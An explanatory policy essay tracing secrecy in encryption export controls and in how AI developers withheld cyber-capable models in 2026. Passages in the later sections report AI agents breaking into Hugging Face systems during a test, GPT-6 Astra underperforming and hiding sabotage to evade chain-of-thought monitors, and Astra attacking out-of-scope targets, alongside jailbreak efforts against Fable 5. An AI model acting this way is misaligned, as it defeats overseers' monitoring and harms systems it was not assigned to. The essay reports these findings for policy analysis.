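In a May 1978 memo, the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required government permission to disclose privately developed cryptographic ideas. According to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), the memo was internal and did not bind other agencies. Most researchers therefore had no way of knowing about it until a congressional committee reprinted it in the record of its 1980 hearings.

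In 1980, at the request of the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of research papers but rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. The group had neither sought nor obtained security clearances. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary procedure instead:

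1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and decide which areas of research it wanted to review.
2. Authors would send their papers to the NSA at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. The NSA would return the papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
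5. Authors and journals could decline to take part or to make the changes.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that basic research was difficult to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems.

Accounts conflict on how well the procedure worked. Pierce declared it a failure and quoted a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Wallerstein reported that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA raised security concerns about two and settled both with the authors. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that research appeared to have suffered no lasting harm.

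The number of papers is better evidence than the verdict Pierce quoted. It may overstate how many researchers took part, however, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography work. Pierce was also judging the procedure against the NSA's goal of reviewing every paper, which no voluntary scheme could guarantee. The NSA similarly worried that one "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had a few dozen researchers and one agency that understood their work.

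### The 40-bit arrangement

The State Department formally licensed encryption exports, but the NSA did the technical review. According to GAO, the detailed criteria for deciding which products were munitions were generally classified. Companies could infer some of them from past approvals and refusals, or ask the NSA about a planned product. Unlike CoCom's private agreements between governments, these criteria were unpublished rules that a government applied to its own companies.

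In 1991 CoCom's members agreed to drop mass-market encryption software from one of their lists. In January 1992 the State Department proposed moving such software to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, because it thought nobody could control the export of programs already on sale everywhere. The Defense Department refused, and the NSA appealed to an under secretary of state and won.

The Software Publishers Association, a trade body, meanwhile negotiated with the NSA and the White House's National Security Council. According to *PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement* (1992), a mailing-list post from June, the talks fell through around the time they became public. They must have resumed, because Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the final agreement to 17 July. That month the State Department introduced a faster review for mass-market software that used RC2 or RC4, two proprietary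 algorithms, with keys of up to 40 bits. Any RSA keys could be up to 512 bits long. The National Security Council would also meet software companies twice a year so that they could ask for longer keys as computers got faster.

Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* cites critics who said 40-bit keys gave a false sense of security. The Bureau's 1976 estimate supports them. It implies that machines that needed 17,000 years for a 56-bit key could have tried every 40-bit key in about 95 days, and computers had become much faster since.

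The trade association negotiated for software companies, and the people who would depend on 40-bit keys had no representative. Many of them were American, because a company that wanted to sell one version of its product worldwide had to build it to the export limit. CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a post from an advocacy group, quotes the National Research Council's finding that the export rules reduced the strong encryption on sale in the United States.

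### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials worried that a mass market in such phones would obstruct lawful wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the White House responded with an initiative it called voluntary, according to ACM (1994), a report from a professional body for computer scientists. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, in their telephones. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA algorithm. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves.

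The NSA had offered NIST the same technique in 1990, but NIST turned it down because it wanted a public algorithm that could also run in software. By the time NIST asked for the public's views in 1993, the NSA had been developing the system for more than three years. Almost all the written comments opposed the proposed standard, but NIST adopted it in February 1994, so the process consulted the public without meeting Bovens's definition of accountability.

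The Clipper chip scheme depended on buyers, because it could preserve wiretaps only if ordinary customers chose telephones with the chip, and few did. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the key escrow meant to allow wiretaps. The government had not published Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, but it had disclosed enough of the rest of the policy for outsiders to find mistakes in it.

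### *Bernstein v. United States*

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

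The government said it was regulating what the code could do, not what it expressed, because anyone could feed source code to a computer and obtain a working encryption device. Bernstein's side replied that cryptographers also use source code to explain their ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Justice Department had reached a similar conclusion about cryptographic ideas in its 1978 memo.

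A panel of the federal appeals court upheld her judgement by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and gave applicants no proper review by a court. A licensing system with clear standards and prompt judicial review might therefore have survived. The appeals court withdrew the ruling later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. As with the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could settle the constitutional question.

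### The 1996 committee and its clearances

Congress asked for an independent study of cryptography policy in November 1993. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, appointed a committee of 16. Its members included former NSA deputy director Ann Caracristi, former attorney general Benjamin Civiletti, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer whose team had presented work at the symposium that Meyer warned about.

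The committee had to address Inman's 1982 argument that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself, so the public could not review them. If he was right, outsiders could never judge the policy. Defenders of secret policies often said, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". The committee described this as a plea for trust, which would not reassure people who already suspected the government of hiding bad policies.

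The National Research Council's committee tested the claim by finding out what the government knew. Thirteen members held full security clearances and received classified briefings, and the law that ordered the study required defence agencies to cooperate. The members tried to ask what worried outsiders would have asked. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee's report, says the cleared members agreed that the classified details mattered for a decision "tomorrow" in a specific case, but were not particularly relevant to the general direction of policy. For example, an official making a specific decision needs to know which countries are carrying out a particular intelligence activity, while someone debating export policy only needs to know that some countries are friendly and others are not. The report has no classified annex.

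The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld something. It thought this unlikely, because several members had long experience of the agencies' classified work and heard nothing that contradicted it. The agencies also had a strong incentive to present their best case. Readers still had to trust the 13 members, but these included sceptics of the government as well as former officials. The Study Group of 1980 could not offer this assurance, because it had worked without clearances.

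The committee also found no document, classified or unclassified, that fully described the policy under which officials had been refusing exports for years, and no clear written statement of it beyond generalities. It recommended no restrictions on encryption within the United States and a gradual relaxation of the export controls, with 56-bit DES products easily exportable. Herb Lin, the committee's study director, told Nextgov (*NRC report urges shift in info security policies*, 1996) that the idea was to use market forces and not fight them.

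### The evidence for the government's case

The government had two main concerns. One was that foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, or learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. The other was that criminals might use encryption to defeat lawful wiretaps. In 1991 the FBI said such encryption would create a sanctuary from court-authorised evidence-gathering.

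There is good public evidence that codebreaking is valuable. Pierce cites the American victory at Midway in 1942 and the arms talks of 1972, when the NSA deciphered confidential Soviet negotiating positions. There is also evidence that disclosing it can do damage. After press reports in 1986 that the United States had read Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin, Libya changed its codes and bought advanced encryption equipment from a Swiss firm. But Libya could buy that equipment regardless of American export rules.

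Officials published much less about whether the export controls preserved this intelligence. GAO did not evaluate the security concerns, and the FBI declined to brief it on encryption. An audience member at one of Lin's talks, writing as Decius (1996), reported that Lin said the FBI could not provide one example of a wiretap that encryption had thwarted. This account is second-hand, but later official figures are consistent with it. The federal courts' wiretap report for 2000 recorded encryption in 22 wiretaps, and the encryption did not prevent investigators from obtaining the plain text in any of them.

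The FBI had examples of criminals who used encryption. Its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had kept encrypted files about a plot to blow up American airliners. This example did not show that export controls would keep encryption from terrorists.

One aim of the policy was to keep strong encryption uncommon, so the low wiretap figures do not prove that officials were wrong to worry. Public evidence cannot show how much intelligence the controls saved. The best indirect evidence is that the 13 cleared members heard the agencies' classified case and still favoured loosening the controls, though not removing them completely.

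### How the rules loosened

In late 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. From 30 December companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let authorised officials recover the keys. This requirement served the same purpose as Clipper without requiring the chip. Two years later the government dropped the key-recovery condition. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes the new rule, which let companies export 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a single technical review.

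On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department removed the limit on key length for most exports to companies and individuals. It still required a one-time review, embargoed countries it considered sponsors of terrorism, and applied tighter rules to many sales to foreign governments. Authors could post publicly available source code on the internet if they notified the government. A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) extended the simpler mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, after a 30-day review.

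The change had several causes. Bernstein's case threatened the licensing system, but foreign competition had weakened the controls before he sued. Trade associations had told GAO that about 16 companies in six countries were already selling encryption products abroad. The Software Publishers Association estimated the potential American share of the foreign market at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, although GAO said nobody could quantify the sales lost to export controls. Researchers were also publicly showing how little protection the permitted keys gave.

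### Broken keys and the remains of export-grade encryption

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher, with about 120 workstations and some larger machines | About 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers across the internet | 140 days after the contest opened |
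| July 1998 | 56 bits | A purpose-built machine from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine with internet volunteers | About 22 hours |

The 1998 machine cost less than $250,000, compared with the $72 million predicted in 1976. It tested around 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. By the time the government freed exports of 56-bit encryption at the end of that year, a private group had already broken it.

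The old limits continued to weaken security after the government dropped them. Browsers and web servers had included weak "export-grade" modes to comply with the rules, and many programmers never removed those modes. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker between a browser and a website force some connections to use 512-bit RSA keys, the length in the 1992 arrangement. In University of Michigan scans, about 37 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were nearly 10 per cent of the million most popular domains.

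Two months later an overlapping team of researchers disclosed Logjam, which exploited a similar weakness in Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains. These percentages count websites that an attacker could have targeted, and nobody has established how many attacks took place. Programmers are partly to blame for leaving the old modes in place for 15 years, but they had added them because of the export rules. Many of the people exposed in 2015 were Americans, whose communications the rules were never meant to weaken.

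## How developers withhold their own models, and what they must publish

The largest AI developers publish the criteria they use to restrict their own models, but they also write and apply those criteria and can change them. In the encryption dispute of the 1990s, by contrast, officials kept their criteria classified, and American companies had to guess at them. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set an early precedent for withholding a model in February 2019, when it partly withheld GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November.

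OpenAI followed a more formal procedure for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 with limits on its most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI announced the main stages of the decision as they happened, so outsiders can compare what it did with a rule it had published more than a year earlier.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI abilities that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds in each field, High and Critical.

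The cybersecurity thresholds use a few technical terms. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra protections that make flaws more difficult to find and use.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can do either of these | What OpenAI committed to do |
|---|---|---|
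| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Put safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use, and secure the model against theft |
| Critical | Without human help, find flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working zero-day exploits for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Apply safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs |

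The High and Critical levels overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A model can therefore write zero-day exploits and still be below Critical. It reaches Critical if it can write them for "many" systems without help, but OpenAI gave no number for "many".

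OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests but bases its final determination on a judgement of all the evidence. This lets the company discount a score it has reason to distrust, but it also means that an outsider could not work out the determination even with every published score.

The promise in the Critical row is both the strictest and the vaguest. In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it built one. It listed security practices for High models in an appendix but left the Critical standard for later. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a blog that follows AI companies, objected that the responses to Critical capabilities were still unspecified and expressed doubt that the document amounted to much of a commitment.

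### Who recommends and who decides

The framework assigns each part of the decision to someone inside the company:

1. Staff test the model, using a version that rarely refuses requests, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group recommends release, more evaluation or stronger protections.
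4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, decides after a year whether to reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, which makes the board a forum in Bovens's sense, though one inside the company. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. Customers, competitors and outside researchers have no way to appeal under the framework.

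### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not among the agents. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

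OpenAI made the threshold decision for a separate reason. After several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing.

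This was a very shallow secret on Pozen's scale. People outside the company learned of the possible danger within a day, while the model was still unreleased. They could not check the evidence, because the announcement contained no test results.

Under the controls described in the 18 August post, a monitoring system would alert staff if it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitored work needed roughly 20 per cent more computing. Many Astra workloads and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still paused.

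OpenAI restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated Astra the company's first Critical model and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, and restarted the large run before it formally designated the model Critical. In its defence, "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, and by 18 August the company had described many of the controls that such a model would need. But it said the same day that it still had to revise the framework to bring those safeguards together. At that point the controls were a set of measures in blog posts, with no published Critical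 standard that an outsider could use to judge whether they were enough.

OpenAI has since regularly described the controls it applies before releasing a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups controls by stage: isolated computing environments during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

### The evidence for the designation

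OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. Irregular, a security company, ran some of the tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking through software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
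| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI warned that this score was probably inflated, because the model's training data may have included information about old flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

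The most direct evidence came from trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. In 29 hours, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

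Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Its testers saw Astra exploit zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

These tests are strong evidence that Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. They are weaker evidence that it met the exact wording of the threshold, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. The published trials cover one browser and one operating system, and in the browser trial the experts had to point the model at the right version. The framework also requires a model to work without human intervention, which OpenAI paraphrased in its 1 September announcement as "without a person guiding each step", an easier condition to satisfy. The company may have other evidence that it cannot safely publish. If it was wrong,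 it erred towards caution, since the designation obliged it to do more.

OpenAI withheld the names of the affected products and the details of the exploits, and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. This is close to how an outsider would want evidence separated from dangerous detail, because readers can learn what kind of target the model compromised, how long that took and how much help the model had.

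### The evidence for the safeguards

A decision to release a Critical model also depends on its safeguards, which outsiders have less information to judge. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests that used jailbreak prompts written to defeat earlier models, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the full system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. But OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

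OpenAI also published a finding that counted against releasing Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. When testers instructed Astra to evade these monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test undetected, and it sometimes concealed sabotage.

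On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to qualify its claims about Astra's behaviour. One of these claims concerned a trap that staff had built after the Hugging Face break-in to test whether a model would attack nearby security systems when its assigned task was too hard. In the version reported on 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. In the revised card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

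The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI says contains details that could help attackers. The public can read the conclusion and much of the supporting data, but not the full report that the advisory group and the company's leadership relied on for the decision. The 1 September announcement does not name the person who made the decision.

### Who gets the advanced functions

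OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions rather than the whole model. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a form of access called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a date for the broad release and expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

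The two kinds of access differ mostly in how often Astra completes requests for offensive techniques that defenders also use. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real) with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue is still a restricted service, since Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks.

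Organisations apply for access on behalf of their teams. Individuals must verify their identity and switch on extra account security. OpenAI is also restricting access for entities and jurisdictions it considers high-risk. It did not name the first testers in its announcement or explain how it had chosen them. By November OpenAI had another product in this field, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in the news listing on its *Safety* page.

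### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026, Anthropic imposed a broader restriction by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offering it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because they could fix flaws the model found in the software they look after.

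Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview followed a less definite rule than OpenAI's. Anthropic has a framework of thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote in the model's system card that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company relied on its judgement about what the model could do. The evidence it published included descriptions of flaws that vendors had already repaired. For some unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document that does not reveal the document's contents. Once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed since the hash was published. Until then, readers cannot find out whether the developer's claims are true.

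Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, but limited access at launch doesn't prove that a model has crossed one. Companies also release products gradually when they are short of computing capacity or want feedback from a few customers. Outsiders can't tell a safety restriction from an ordinary product launch unless the developer states its reason.

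Of the three cases, OpenAI's is the easiest to check against a rule written beforehand. Anthropic's restriction kept its model from more people than OpenAI's did. Neither company let outsiders help decide who received access.

### What a developer can change alone

A developer can change the rules it sets for itself. OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made one team responsible for safety drills and for coordinating outside audits. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave the drills a lower priority, moved persuasion out of the framework and promised third-party testing only where it judged this warranted and feasible. It announced these changes in a change log and did not need anyone's consent to make them.

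Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

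The argument for the change is that a careful company achieves little by pausing alone if less careful rivals continue and set the standard for everyone. This argument is stronger when competitors publish their weights, as DeepSeek does in China, because no filter or account check can then limit how people use the model. But a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. Customers and officials who had relied on the old pledge could not enforce it.

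OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it rigorously confirms the facts and finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of these conditions.

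Shared rules would reduce the pressure to make such exceptions. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called on leading developers to adopt common capability thresholds. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate protections before its models passed the next threshold, so that a cautious firm would not lose business to a reckless one. It would first have to show that people could still monitor the system adequately.

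### The objection that withholding is marketing

Sceptics reasonably suspect that these announcements serve the developer's commercial interests. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells investors and customers that the model is very powerful. It can give early access to large firms whose business it wants, while small security companies and independent researchers wait. If governments turn its thresholds into law, newcomers may find compliance harder to afford than incumbents do.

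Independent tests are the best answer to the charge that a developer has exaggerated what its model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which showed that Anthropic had not invented the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The simulation had no active defenders, so it did not establish that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

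*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article in The Next Web, describes the institute's trials of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, partly because it avoided the trap described earlier. OpenAI's test and the institute's measured different situations, so both results can be correct, but a customer who read only OpenAI's figures would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

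Such tests can confirm that a capability exists, but they provide much less evidence about whether a particular restriction is the right response or whether the developer distributed access fairly. The timing of Astra's release also leaves room to suspect a publicity motive, since OpenAI announced the model's most alarming rating and its imminent sale in the same post. However, the company reported that its new security controls caused great cost and delays to its research. It published no figures that would let anyone weigh those costs against the publicity.

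The worry about incumbents is more persuasive than the claim that the danger is invented. If a capability is real, early access to it is more valuable, and the developer alone decides who gets it. OpenAI's November proposal included an aim to avoid giving any one company a monopoly. Published selection criteria and a way to contest a refusal would help a small firm more than that stated aim.

### What the law makes developers publish

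Developers published all of this voluntarily until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and made some of it mandatory. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and any general restrictions on use.

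California officials receive more information than the public does. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

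A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others. A company that keeps a dangerous model secret and entirely in-house therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it, though officials may learn of the risks in confidence. Giving the model to selected customers for their own work counts as release, but giving it to outsiders mainly for testing does not. Mythos Preview's users were defenders doing real security work, so a limited release like this would normally require a report.

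SB 53 holds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, but that framework may not contain every promise the company has made. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices met legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. California may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the commitment to halt at Critical.

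New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check things that readers of a system card can't, such as whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended a release before the chief executive approved it.

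The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Developers can follow its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send their full framework and a detailed report on each high-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore has to trust the AI Office to question developers about evidence that only officials can see.

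| Rule | What the public sees | What only officials see | Restrictions requested by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No specific duty to reveal the request |
| New York, RAISE Act | The framework, from 2027 | Incident reports | No specific duty to reveal the request |
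| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | No specific duty, and national security law can justify redactions |

These rules concern the developer's own risks, tests and incidents. If officials privately asked a company to limit a model to approved customers, the company might have to list the limit in its California report as a condition of use, but it would not have to say that the government requested it. Auditors checking whether a developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois, would have no obvious reason to look for the request either. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would be taking a legal risk if it invented a safety finding to explain the limit, but probably not if it gave no reason.

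## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Europe apply to the companies that build AI models but not to the officials who regulate them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic announced the order that evening, but the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The order lasted 18 days.

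The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained when it launched them. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to the defenders in Project Glasswing. A user who got completely past Fable 5's classifiers would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

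Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not rule this out. Its main concern was a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, rather than a narrow one, which unlocks a single behaviour. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws, and had not found one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

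| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
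| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not their citizenship.

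Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times.

The only evidence that Anthropic could not sort its users is its own statement, but the claim is easy to believe because the product had gone on general sale just three days earlier. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown might also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage put more pressure on officials than a partial one would have.

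Anthropic knew the nationality of its own staff, so the order could have been counterproductive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while testing them (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

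### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

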